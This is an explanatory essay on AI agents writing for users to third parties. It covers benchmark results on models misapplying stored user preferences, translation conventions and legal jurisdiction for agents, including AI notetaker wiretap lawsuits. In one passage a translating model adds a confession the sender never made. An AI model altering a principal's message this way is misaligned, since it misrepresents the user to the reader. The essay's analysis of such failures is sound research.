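| Model | Unsuitable applied, default prompt | Unsuitable applied, extra sentences | Suitable applied, default prompt | Suitable applied, extra sentences |
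|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of these four to the best. The extra sentences don't identify the unsuitable preferences, so the model must have been able to work that out already. Much of its 86.48% therefore came from how it understood the request, and little from ignorance of how people write to officials. (The gap between its 12.80% and Claude's 14.04% is too small to mean much when the judge and the human disagreed on about one item in nine.)

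The extra sentences also changed the effect of reasoning. With them, the reasoning version of Qwen3 did better than the ordinary version on both rates. Reasoning seems to help a model do its task as it has interpreted it, and under the default prompt Qwen3 seems to have interpreted the task as using the preferences.

The two-sentence fix is simple, and any operator whose agent writes to third parties could add something like it today, but it doesn't solve the problem. At 12.80%, Gemini 3 Pro would still include about four unsuitable preferences in every ten letters, and GPT-5.2 about seven, which few people would accept from a human secretary.

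### How much depends on the prompt and the recipients

The default prompt may have encouraged the behaviour. Under it, the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", and the response is to be the letter alone, so a model that takes this literally will put the jokes in the letter. The wording follows OpenAI's memory template of September 2025, so the researchers didn't invent it to make models fail. Still, 86.48% is Gemini 3 Pro's rate under one prompt, and an operator with a better prompt might see a rate much closer to 13%.

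The choice of recipients matters more for testing whose context a model uses. All 39 are officials, professionals, employers, landlords or institutions, and a formal letter suits all of them. A model that wrote formally to everybody would have a low misapplication rate, and it could do well on both rates if it kept the bold type. It would be like the agent that uses one fixed time zone for everyone. To detect such a model, the test needed some recipients who would enjoy the emojis, such as the user's sister.

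They deliberately removed doubtful cases. They dropped ten of the original 49 combinations, including one in which the user negotiates shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on how the two get on. They also dropped the 5.7% of candidate preferences on which the annotators disagreed. This makes the high rates harder to dismiss as a difference of taste, since hardly anyone would defend the doughnut joke. But it also means we can learn little from the scores about letters where reasonable people, or [readers from another culture], would disagree about the tone.

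The three annotators were authors of the paper, and no tax official or landlord rated a letter. This hardly matters for jokes, but it might for bold type, because an official who reads hundreds of letters a week could find it helpful or pushy. No real users rated the letters either, and a real user may sincerely want to sign a letter to his landlord "Rambo". If he says so, removing the name would be over-correction.

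In these letters, a style that suits the official also helps the user, since someone with a tax problem gains nothing by annoying the IRS. The test therefore can't show what a model would do for a user who doesn't care how the official reacts.

### Newer models

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out between September and December 2025, and there seem to be no published BenchPreS scores for their successors. The nearest substitute is *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026), which tested eight later models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. *PairPref* kept the stored preference and the user's request the same and changed only the situation. In one pair, the user likes food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and asks what to order at a noodle place. He is eating alone in the first situation, and in the second he is sharing his bowl with someone who has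 been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

In 296 of the 1,227 pairs, the change concerns who benefits from the answer. In others, it concerns companions, as in the noodle case, or things that affect only the user, such as money or time. The model always replies to the user, never to a third party, so this problem is related to writing letters for officials but not identical. But ordering for two raises the same question of whose taste should decide.

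Most models did fairly well when they could choose from four ready-made replies. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that followed the preference in only 11.5% of the situations that called for setting it aside. When the models had to write their own answers, they mostly stuck to the preference. GPT-6 Astra used it in both situations for 71.0% of the scored pairs and gave two suitable answers for 17.9%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 88.7% and 9.3%. A stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two suitable answers to 26.8%, a much smaller improvement than Gemini 3 Pro's in the letters.

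These low scores partly reflect strict marking. An answer counts as using the preference even if it does so only implicitly, and Lu and colleagues left out answers that hedged between two options. Some of the failures are also debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told him to skip the urn and get coffee elsewhere later. The judge marked this as a failure, though someone that particular about coffee might have agreed. Ordering the hottest dish for someone who is already hiccuping is harder to defend. The percentages aren't comparable with those for the letters, but they make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared in newer models.

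### Too much personalisation in replies to the user

Most other work on applying preferences where they aren't wanted concerns answers that only the user reads. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a test called RPEval. The model gets a request and a stored preference, and must choose whether to ignore the preference, let it support a general answer or let it dominate. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, so the model should ignore the preference.

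When they should have ignored the preference, people did so 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28% and GPT-5 12%. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. These three models fit that pattern, but the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst at 6%, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

Their results also suggest caution about fixing the problem with a prompt. Their reminder to judge whether each memory applied made almost no difference on RPEval, and on failed conversations from a commercial assistant it raised the average severity of errors from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5. The prompt for the letters also told models to suppress what didn't fit, which may be why it worked better, though the tasks and models were different too.

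Feng and colleagues had more success with a method that compares possible intentions. For each one, the model predicts what the user would have typed and checks how close that is to the real request. For example, someone who wanted pounding drums at bedtime would probably have mentioned them. The method reduced the severity on the commercial cases to 1.1. For a letter, the model would also need to consider what the reader expects, which the user's wording may not reveal. Other proposed remedies reorganise the stored memories or train models to use them more selectively.

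*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) includes a case closer to the letters. The user likes concise writing, but the assistant has to write a team report that calls for detail. The user's preference for concise answers shouldn't determine how much detail his colleagues get.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested restraint over a longer history. They built 200 simulated users from anonymised social media activity and checked, among other things, whether a model would leave a sensitive event, such as a divorce, out of an answer that didn't need it. Scores ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, when it read the user's full history, to 77.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched the history as an agent. Replacing the full history with a short written summary raised Gemini's score to 60.2% but left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged. On general questions that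 needed no personalisation, all the systems scored between 75% and 87%. These failures can embarrass or annoy the user, but they don't involve applying the user's preferences to a letter meant for someone else.

One of the other tasks does involve a third party, a friend whose direct message the agent answers for the user. Jiang and colleagues check that the reply addresses the message and sounds like the user. Scores ranged from 58.8% to 78.3%. An agent can lose marks here for being too formal, because the friend expects the user's usual tone, and emojis that would be wrong in a letter to the IRS may be appropriate.

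## Translating and writing for a reader with other conventions

Even when an agent translates every word correctly, the reader can misunderstand the message if their conventions about times, dates or politeness differ from the principal's. This kind of mistake is harder to notice than jokes in a letter to a tax official, because the message looks normal.

### Half six on 04/05

Suppose a user in London tells an agent to write to a driver, "Collect the boxes at half six on 04/05." In Britain, "half six" is 6:30 and 04/05 is 4 May. A word-for-word German translation of "half six" is *halb sechs*, which means halfway to six, or 5:30. Germans also put the day before the month, so a German driver would arrive on the right day but an hour early. An American driver may not know what "half six" means, and will read 04/05 as 5 April.

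When translating, the agent should interpret a message by its writer's conventions and phrase it in its reader's. By the user's conventions, the message means 6:30 in the evening on 4 May. The agent should write that as "18:30 Uhr am 4. Mai" for the German driver and "6:30 p.m. on May 4" for the American. When the German replies *halb sechs*, the agent should read that by German conventions and report 5:30 to the user. The rule "use the third party's conventions" is too simple for translation because the agent needs both people's conventions.

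Checking with the user may not help. If the agent translates *halb sechs* back into English word for word, the user sees "half six", which is what he wrote, and approves it. Spelling out the month and using the 24-hour clock is safer, since hardly anyone misreads "18:30 on 4 May".

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) measured how well five small models translate times, dates and numbers between English and German. A model earned one point for the right value and another for the right format. Both matter, because 123.456 is about 123 in English and more than 123,000 in German. The best model, Qwen3 4B, scored 92.2% on numbers when translating from English into German, but 81.4% on dates and 72.9% on times. Across all models and tasks, plain translation averaged 50.3%. Hints about each language's formats raised this to 53.3%, and naming the exact locale, such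 as British English, made almost no difference.

All five models are small enough to run on a home computer, and the leading models probably do much better. The test also doesn't cover expressions like "half six", and it can't detect the 04/05 mistake because the scoring program accepted both British and American readings of an English date.

### What the original leaves open

Clock times have a right answer, but other choices are harder because the target language requires a detail the original doesn't give. English uses "you" for both a friend and a judge, while French has the informal *tu* and the formal *vous*. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, give the example "I am glad that you agree", from a sarcastic chat between two women who are friends. A model given no information about the chat used *vous* and wrote "content(e)" to cover either a male or a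 female writer. When the researchers described the chat, it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement."

In Spanish the choice also depends on the country. As *Crossing Borders Without Crossing Boundaries* (2025) explains, Spaniards say *vosotros* to a group of friends and *ustedes* on formal occasions, while Latin Americans say *ustedes* to any group. An agent that translates an English user's message for friends in Madrid should therefore write *vosotros*. But if a Mexican user wrote *ustedes* himself, the agent should keep it, because his friends know where he is from and *vosotros* would sound affected.

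Japanese and Korean verbs mark respect, so a translator who leaves out pronouns still has to choose a level of politeness. The right form depends on the writer as well as the reader, since an intern and a company president address the same manager differently. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes J-PragEval, a test built around such relationships. In one type of item, a junior employee might be addressing a client's senior manager, and the model must pick the suitable verb form over four others that mean the same thing but are wrong in politeness. Other items depend on who belongs to the speaker's group. Japanese has two verbs for giving, *ageru* for gifts to others and *kureru* for gifts to the speaker's side. An agent that writes for a user has to treat the user's family and colleagues as its own side.

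Hindi and Bengali can also mark respect for the person being discussed. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (2025) studied this by having models write a paragraph in English and then translate it. The English text had no honorifics to copy, so the models had to choose how much respect to show each person.

Grading these choices is difficult too. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found that model judges confused *haeyo* and *hapsyo*, two neighbouring levels of Korean politeness. Their agreement with human raters was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 when the researchers added a simple check of the verb endings. Politeness scores from a model judge alone may therefore be unreliable.

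Names, units and background knowledge need judgement as well. A Japanese work email normally uses the supervisor's family name, but a plane ticket needs the name exactly as it appears in the passport. "About five miles" should become "about eight kilometres", not 8.05. A 3/8-inch bolt should stay a 3/8-inch bolt, because a supplier who reads "9.5 mm" may send a 10 mm one. A German client may not know when Thanksgiving is, so "after Thanksgiving" needs a date. Sometimes the translator should remove an explanation. If an English article on Hungary explains that Hungarians put the family name first, a translation for Hungarian readers can leave that out.

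### The reader's purpose and the list of errors

The German translation scholar Hans Vermeer developed skopos theory, named after a Greek word for purpose, in the 1970s. It holds that a translation should be judged by how well it serves its purpose, so a contract has no single correct translation. A manager who wants to know what she is committing to needs a short, plain version, while a court needs every clause in its place.

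The theory leaves open whose purpose an agent should serve. Normally it is the user's, since he commissions the translation, and the reader's conventions determine how to achieve it. But a landlord may want a lease translated so that tenants will sign it without understanding it, and a translation could serve that purpose well. Christiane Nord, another German theorist, added a requirement that the translator be loyal to the author and the readers as well as to the client.

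Companies that want to score the translations they buy can use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of error types from which each company picks the ones it cares about. The version on the website of W3C, the web standards body, has eight main branches, including accuracy, fluency, style and locale convention. On another W3C page, locale convention includes the formats of addresses, dates, currency, measurements and telephone numbers. Culture-specific references come under a separate branch, verity.

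These categories are of limited help with *halb sechs*. If a German letter says "6:30 PM", it has a locale-convention error, but the driver will still come on time. *Halb sechs* is good German, so the error is one of accuracy, and a reviewer who reads only the German text will miss it. The same is true of 04/05 in a letter to an American, and such mistakes do the most harm because they look right in the reader's own format.

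MQM reviewers also judge a translation against specifications that the client and translator have agreed on. An agent rarely gets such specifications. Its principal might say only "send this to Berlin", and the agent has to work out the rest.

### Telling the model who will read it

Merx and colleagues measured how much a short brief helps by having models translate English sentences with and without a note on the audience, tone and purpose. A judge model scored each translation from 0 to 100 for meaning and, separately, for "adaptedness", or how well it suits the purpose in the note. Native speakers of five languages rated a sample to check the judge. In models with at least 12 billion parameters, the note raised adaptedness by 10.2 points and the meaning score by 2.6. In a larger test covering more than 50 languages, one of these models gained 20 to 28 points in Arabic and Japanese, where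 grammar marks social distinctions heavily.

Part of this gain comes from the method, because the judge always had the note and scored the plain translations against it, though the model had never received it. Still, adaptedness captures something that a check on meaning misses. One annotator gave a Khmer translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness because its tone was too harsh. Scores on two standard automatic metrics, XCOMET-XL and ChrF++, were even lower when the models had the note, so a developer who relies on those metrics may choose a model whose translations are stiffer.

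The results also suggest that models don't adapt without a brief because they use the context only after putting it into words. When Merx and colleagues showed Gemma 3 27B the surrounding paragraph with the target sentence marked, adaptedness fell by 2.3 points. When the model first wrote its own brief from the same paragraph, adaptedness rose by 6.5 points, compared with 9.1 for a brief that a person had revised. The two extra sentences in the prompt for the letters to officials may have worked like a brief.

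Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found the same gap with units of measurement. A conversation contained clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French shop, and the user then asked about a picture of an object such as a thermometer. After one clue, the best models could name the country about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. Telling models to work out the country before answering largely closed the gap in the stronger ones. These mistakes aren't wrong-party errors, because the reader is the user, but an agent that makes them with its own user may well make them with other people.

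Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested a case closer to an agent's work. Staff at a large American technology company wrote five emails from an employee to a supervisor, including a refusal and a request for more time. GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, translated them into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second also said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for suitable politeness, and the third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette. With the first prompt, the model kept the American first names and attached *-san* or *-sama* to them, but it used family names when the prompt described the reader.

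Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated all the translations on a seven-point scale. Average appropriateness was 5.52 with the bare prompt, 5.72 when the prompt described the reader and 5.83 with the etiquette lesson. Willingness to go along with the email rose from 5.41 with the bare prompt to 5.64 with the longest one. These gains are modest, and the difference in appropriateness between the two better prompts could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from saying who would read the email, which an agent usually knows.

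### A style that belongs to neither person

An agent can also ignore both people and write the way its model tends to write. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with a draft whose style isn't theirs. They analysed emails from 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time workers. Everyone wrote three emails in their own language to a supervisor they had supposedly known for years, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first without AI, and for the other two they could generate an AI draft and edit or ignore it.

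One draft was "low-context", meaning direct and explicit, and the other was "high-context", meaning indirect and apologetic. The high-context request for leave, for instance, included repeated apologies and described the request as selfish. To measure style, the researchers counted high-context markers, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words. When writing alone, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans did.

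| Participants | Change with low-context draft | Change with high-context draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

*Change in high-context markers per 100 words, compared with the email each person wrote alone.*

Both groups' emails shifted towards the style of the drafts, and shifted much more when the draft clashed with the writer's habits. Sakai and colleagues conclude that mismatched drafts are more disruptive, but most of the result can be explained more simply by how little people edited. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If nearly everyone sends the draft almost unchanged, their emails end up similar in style, and the people whose own style was furthest from the draft's have moved the most. In the statistical model, each extra marker in a person's own email went with a shift of 0.93 in the other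 direction, which is close to what we would see if nobody had edited the draft.

Each participant wrote in their own language to a familiar boss, so the writer and the imagined reader presumably shared conventions. The experiment therefore measures how far the sender's style moves towards the AI's, not wrong-party error. But it shows that a third source of context, the model's own default, can displace the conventions of both people, and that the sender may not stop it.

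The size of the shift reflects what people accept, not how far an ordinary draft would move them, because the researchers chose the most direct and the most apologetic of six drafts for each scenario. They also excluded people who didn't generate both drafts, which left 96.6% of the Japanese but only 64.0% of the Americans. The models' ordinary drafts varied with the language of the prompt, averaging 10.48 markers per 100 words with Japanese prompts and 7.75 with English ones.

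Factual questions show a model's default more clearly. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency number, in 12 languages and without naming a country. In languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer, which would have fitted by coincidence about 26% of the time. Models often gave it alongside a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of responses they gave it instead of the local answer. For example, a model asked in French when the constitution was signed replied 17 September 1787. Models trained to follow instructions favoured American answers more than the versions without that training.

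Models don't always default to American conventions. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) found that they tend to use the units of the place under discussion, giving distances between German cities in kilometres and between American cities in miles. This also causes mistakes, because a reader in Berlin asking how far Chicago is from Boston would still want kilometres. When Miao and colleagues gave no clues to the user's country, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly used metric units but gave every price in dollars.

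An agent may use American conventions for a reader who doesn't share them because it applies the user's context to the reader (wrong-party error), or because it defaults to American conventions whoever the user is. When the user is American, both causes produce the same email, so telling them apart requires a user from somewhere else, such as Nairobi.

### Where adapting becomes rewriting

In one of the emails that Tenzer and colleagues had translated, an employee asks for two more days because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. With the etiquette lesson in its prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase that means "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as a successful adaptation, since Japanese writers often criticise themselves before asking a favour. But the employee had not admitted any such failure. A Japanese supervisor may read the phrase as a formality, or may remember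 it when the report is late again. The native speakers saw only the Japanese text, so their ratings don't show whether the sender would have stood by the phrase.

An agent has good reasons to stay close to the original. The user has to answer for what goes out in his name, and he often can't read it. Readers may also want to know what he actually said, particularly if they will rely on it later. And it is only a guess that a country's norms fit one reader. A manager in Osaka who has spent ten years with American colleagues may prefer a short email, and may find elaborate humility from an American odd.

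But a literal translation can still be unfaithful. The German *halb sechs* means 5:30, but "half six" means 6:30 to a British reader. Using someone's first name can be friendly in Seattle but sound disrespectful in Tokyo. Adapting such things preserves what the writer meant. A reasonable test is whether the user would object if someone explained the translated message to him. He would hardly mind that it uses the supervisor's family name, but he might well mind that it contains a confession. An agent can adapt formats and forms of address by itself, but it should ask before it adds or removes an admission, a promise or a refusal. When the exact wording matters, as in a quotation from a contract, the agent can keep the original and add an explanation in brackets, such as "04/05 [4 May]".

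Live interpreting makes this harder, because the speaker may want to offend. Suppose a user is negotiating with a supplier in Osaka through an agent that interprets, and says, "That offer is an insult. Stop wasting my time." The agent could turn this into a polite remark that the price is a little difficult, but that would mislead both of them. The supplier would be more comfortable but wouldn't know that the user is about to walk out, and the user would think he had delivered a warning. Anthropic's constitution asks for honesty towards the other side as well as consideration, and the supplier is better off hearing the insult. If the agent isn't willing to pass on a remark, such as a racial slur, it should say so openly and not replace it with something milder.

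Now suppose the user just says, "No, we can't do that." An American may mean nothing unfriendly by this, but Tenzer and colleagues note that a direct refusal can seem brusque in Japanese. Here the agent should choose a gentler form that is still clearly a refusal. In both cases it aims to give the supplier the impression the user meant to give. The user's tone of voice and the conversation so far will often show which case it is, and the user and agent can also agree beforehand how the agent should handle harsh remarks.

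If the agent still can't tell, it should probably stay close to what the user said. Too much bluntness may lose him the deal, but in a live conversation he can see the supplier's reaction and apologise. If the agent softens a remark by mistake, neither of them can notice. This argument is weaker for email, because the user can't see the reader's face, but the agent then has time to ask the user.

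The supplier's replies need interpreting too. Tenzer and colleagues give the example of a Japanese colleague who, asked whether a report will be ready by five, answers "It is possible" to express doubt. An agent that passes on only the words may leave the user expecting the report, while one that says "no" reports an answer the colleague didn't give. The agent can instead translate the sentence literally and tell the user privately that it may signal hesitation. It shouldn't interpret the user's words for the supplier in the same way without the user's consent. Explaining that the user always talks like this and isn't really about to leave would help the supplier understand him, but it would also give away his bargaining position.

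## Which jurisdiction's law applies to the person affected

A user can insist on writing to someone in Osaka in his own blunt style and accept the result, but he has less say over which law applies. When a dispute crosses a border, a court first has to use *choice-of-law* rules to decide which country's or state's law to apply. Lawyers have worked on the question of whose context governs for much longer than AI developers have, and their answers don't always favour the affected person. Some rules select the law of the place where she lives, others the law of the place where the principal lives, and occasionally they select the law of a place where neither lives.

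### A lamp that fails after thirty months

Suppose a lamp shop in Berlin sells online across Europe. A customer in Madrid complains that her lamp has stopped working after two and a half years, and the shop's owner tells an agent to answer her. German law generally gives buyers two years to claim for a defect, but Spanish consumer law gives her three. An agent that applies German law will tell her she is too late.

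Courts in the EU, except in Denmark, settle such questions with *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008* (2008), known as Rome I, which determines what law governs a contract. Article 6 covers consumers, meaning people who buy from a business for private purposes. It applies the law of the country where the consumer habitually lives if the business operates in that country or directs its activities there, and the contract falls within those activities. The shop sells to Spain, so the customer has her third year and the agent's letter is wrong.

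Now suppose the buyer is a hotel in Madrid. A hotel isn't a consumer, so the default in Article 4 applies, and for a sale of goods that is the law of the country where the seller is based. The hotel's claim falls under German law and is probably too late. (German law here includes a UN convention on international sales, unless the parties have excluded it, but the convention also cuts off complaints after two years.) Both buyers are in the same city and have the same broken lamp, so the agent needs to know what the buyer wanted the lamp for as well as the address. An agent that promised the hotel a third year because of its Madrid address would be over-correcting at the shop's expense.

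Article 6 doesn't protect a consumer whose purchase falls outside its conditions. If the Madrid customer bought her lamp on holiday, from a Berlin shop that sells only to people who walk in, German law applies. A website doesn't count as directing activities to Spain just because people there can open it. The recitals to Rome I quote a declaration that a site's language and currency are irrelevant, though the EU's Court of Justice later accepted a foreign language or currency as evidence that a trader wants customers abroad. Article 6 also excludes services supplied entirely outside the customer's own country. If a user in Madrid has an agent book a room in Berlin and then dispute the bill, the agent shouldn't assume that Spanish consumer law governs the stay.

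The shop's owner might try to avoid this by writing "German law applies" into his terms of sale. Rome I lets the parties to a contract choose its law, but a consumer keeps any protection in her home law that a contract can't remove, so the customer still has three years. In the scheduling cases, by contrast, a user settled the time zone by saying "9 Eastern".

### Where the harm happens and where the data comes from

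For harm that doesn't arise from a contract, EU courts use *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II. Under the general rule in Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, wherever the act that caused it took place. Suppose a user in Lyon lends her flat in Turin to a friend from Vienna. Her agent emails him instructions for the boiler that leave out a safety step, and he burns his hand. Italian law applies because the injury happened in Italy, even though neither of them lives there.

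If the friend also lived in France, French law would apply, because Article 4 makes an exception for people who live in the same country. A court can depart from both rules when the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country, for instance because the two people already have a contract. If the friend were a paying guest, the law that governs the rental might also govern the claim for the burn.

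The EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), sets out when it applies rather than choosing between two countries' laws. Under Article 3(2), it covers organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what people do there. The test is where the person is, regardless of nationality. If a New York shop sells to customers in Germany, an American student in Berlin has GDPR rights against it, but a German who has moved to Los Angeles doesn't get them under this provision.

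The GDPR can also apply because of where the principal is located. Under Article 3(1), the Berlin lamp shop must follow it for all its customers, including one in California. If the shop's agent handled that customer's data under Californian rules alone, the shop would breach the GDPR. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it is unlikely to apply to a user whose agent keeps a list of cousins' birthdays, although the company that runs the agent may still have duties under it.

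### Recording a customer in California

American choice-of-law rules vary by state. Suppose the New York user has an AI notetaker record and transcribe his call with the customer in Los Angeles, and nobody tells her. New York law allows this because one party to the call, the user, consents, and federal law generally allows it too. But the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Another section covers calls that involve a mobile phone, confidential or not. People can sue for $5,000 per violation.

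The California Supreme Court dealt with almost the same situation in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Staff at a brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law, like New York's, requires only one party's consent, so the recordings were legal in Georgia but illegal in California.

The court first found that the two laws conflicted and that each state had a legitimate interest in applying its own. California's interest was in protecting people there from secret recording, and Georgia's was in letting its businesses rely on Georgia's rules. The court then asked which state would lose more if its law gave way. California would lose a great deal, because any company could secretly record Californians by calling from another state. Georgia would lose very little, because its brokers could still record calls and would have to tell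 the client only on calls with California. The court therefore applied California law.

However, the court didn't award the clients money for the old recordings, though they could still ask for an order against future recording. The court thought Georgia's interest was stronger for conduct before the decision, since a business in Atlanta could reasonably have believed that it only had to follow Georgia law. Twenty years later, a company would have trouble making that argument.

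*Kearney* binds only California's courts, and a New York court might weigh the interests differently. The agent doesn't have to settle which law applies, because New York permits secret recording but doesn't require it. If the agent opens with "I'd like to record this call so I can send a summary, is that all right?" and stops recording when the answer is no, it complies with both laws. It also doesn't need to work out where the customer is from her area code, which is as unreliable here as it was for calling hours. Some financial firms are legally required to record certain calls, so their agents have to end such a call if the customer objects.

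An agent that records a call should not go only by the affected person's law. If the user is in Los Angeles and the customer is in New York, New York law would allow him to record the call without her consent, but California law may still bind him because he is recording in California. The agent needs everyone's consent if either person is in a state that requires it. Moving either person can therefore rightly change what the agent must do. If the agent were only choosing when to call the customer, a choice that changed with the user's location would suggest confusion.

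If the customer were in Munich, the agent would be less certain which law covers the recording. Rome II excludes claims about violations of privacy, so courts in different EU countries may use different rules to decide.

### Lawsuits against the notetakers

Much of the current litigation targets the companies that make AI notetakers, regardless of what their users did. An outside company that receives a call's audio may be eavesdropping, even though a participant in the call can't be. On one view, the company is only an extension of the user, like a tape recorder. On another, it is an outsider if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its models.

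Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a case in which the judge took the second view. A woman ordered pizza by phone, and her call went through the servers of ConverseNow, whose AI takes orders for restaurants. The judge let her claims proceed. On that view, an agent's choice of transcription service can create a legal problem even if the agent behaves well.

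The best-known notetaker case is against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. People began suing the company in 2025, and the court has combined their cases. The plaintiffs argue that Otter doesn't get consent from every participant before it starts recording. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the case also concerns companies' use of customers' conversations as training data, so their legal theories could apply to many other products.

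In August 2026 the judge let the main claims proceed. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that they arise under the federal wiretap law, CIPA and an Illinois law on biometric data (here, voice data). The judge dismissed claims that Otter had in effect hacked the plaintiffs' computers, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that Otter did anything illegal.

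Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* describes similar pending suits against other notetakers. The one against Granola resembles the Otter case, and those against Fireflies.ai include claims under the Illinois biometric law. A company with users nationwide can therefore face claims under several states' laws over one product.

Early rulings on AI tools that listen to conversations have gone both ways, and Holland & Knight (2026) found in May that the courts had set no clear rule. Bleicher and Landis (2026) reported in October, in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, that new claims keep coming, against voice agents and built-in assistants as well as notetakers. For a user who just wants notes of a call, asking the other participants first is still the easiest protection.

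### Which country a model assumes

An agent will consult the right law only if it notices that the question depends on a place. There seems to be no published test of whether agents notice this when they act on third parties, but researchers have tested what models assume when a user asks about the law without naming a country. In June 2026, Wang and Suresh gave seven models 60 short prompts such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" (*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, 2026). Four of the models came from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

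Each model received every prompt in English and in Chinese, under three conditions: no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), a system prompt asking for a helpful and concise answer, and one requiring a single best answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses and recorded whether each one relied on the law and institutions of the US, China or another single place, compared several countries, or stayed general.

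When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of their responses to English prompts used an American framework, and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts used a Chinese one. The developer's country mattered much less than the language of the prompt.

| Models developed in | Language of prompt | Framework counted | No system prompt | One answer demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | English | US | 29.2% | 69.6% |
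| China | English | US | 16.1% | 81.1% |
| US | Chinese | China | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| China | Chinese | China | 61.7% | 46.1% |

*Share of responses that relied on the framework shown, from Wang and Suresh.*

In English, models without a system prompt mostly compared countries or answered in general terms, but demanding one answer made them apply American law. In Chinese, about half of the responses already used a Chinese framework, so the demand barely changed the overall share. Models from China became less likely to use Chinese law, because more of their answers became general. Only a few responses to Chinese prompts used American law in any condition.

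The direction was the same in all seven models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one product. The labels are reasonably reliable, since a second person relabelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

But 74.5% is not an error rate, because Wang and Suresh removed country names and local institutions from the prompts, so no answer was right or wrong. An American who types in English would be well served by American law. The prompts also still contained some clues to the country. The English ones use American spelling, as in "labor unions". The Chinese ones use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan, and one names a specific procedure in mainland Chinese law for challenging official decisions. A careful human reader might have guessed the same countries. However, many people in Toronto write in simplified Chinese and need Canadian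 law.

### Real questions and local knowledge

Most people don't write to a chatbot in bare phrases like "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used 3,077 real English questions from people's conversations with chatbots. Among other things, it checked whether a model presented American law, institutions or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere, when nothing in the question pointed to the US. For example, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the model replied with a list that began with the IRS.

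Across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 9.13% of responses did this. That is much lower than the audit's rate, but the two figures measure different things. Many of the real questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so the rate among questions that depend on a country's rules is presumably higher. A response also passed if it clearly stated that it was describing American rules.

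With web search, the average rose to 13.13%, even though the model could look up the rules in other countries. The figure fell from about 14% to 9% for Gemini but rose from about 10% to 21% for Claude, and GPT-5.4 also got worse. If a model leaves the country out of its search, the results may well be mostly American.

These figures are rough. A language model did the marking, and when two of the researchers marked a sample themselves, they agreed only weakly on this criterion, even after discussing their differences. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether advice to earn money through DoorDash assumes an American reader or just gives an example.

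A model can also identify the right jurisdiction but get its law wrong. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (*Place Matters*, 2025) took 100 legal problems from Reddit posts, removed any sign of where they happened, and gave each one to three models as a problem in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a law and summarise the passage they cited. Lawyers then looked up the passage and compared it with the summary.

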